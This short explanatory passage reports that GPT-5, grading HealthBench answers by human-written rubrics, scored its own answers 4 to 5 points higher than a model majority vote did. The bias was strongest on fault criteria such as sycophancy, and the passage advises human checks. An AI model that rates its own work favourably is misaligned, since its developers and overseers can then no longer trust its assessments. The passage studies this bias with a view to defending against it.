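On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by people, GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative advantage of 4 to 5 points out of 100. The reference was a majority vote of models, not doctors. Some models, including the Llama models, showed no self-preference. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. Sycophancy is a fault, so a developer who has a model label its own answers by a rubric that covers sycophancy should have people check a sample of the answers it passes.
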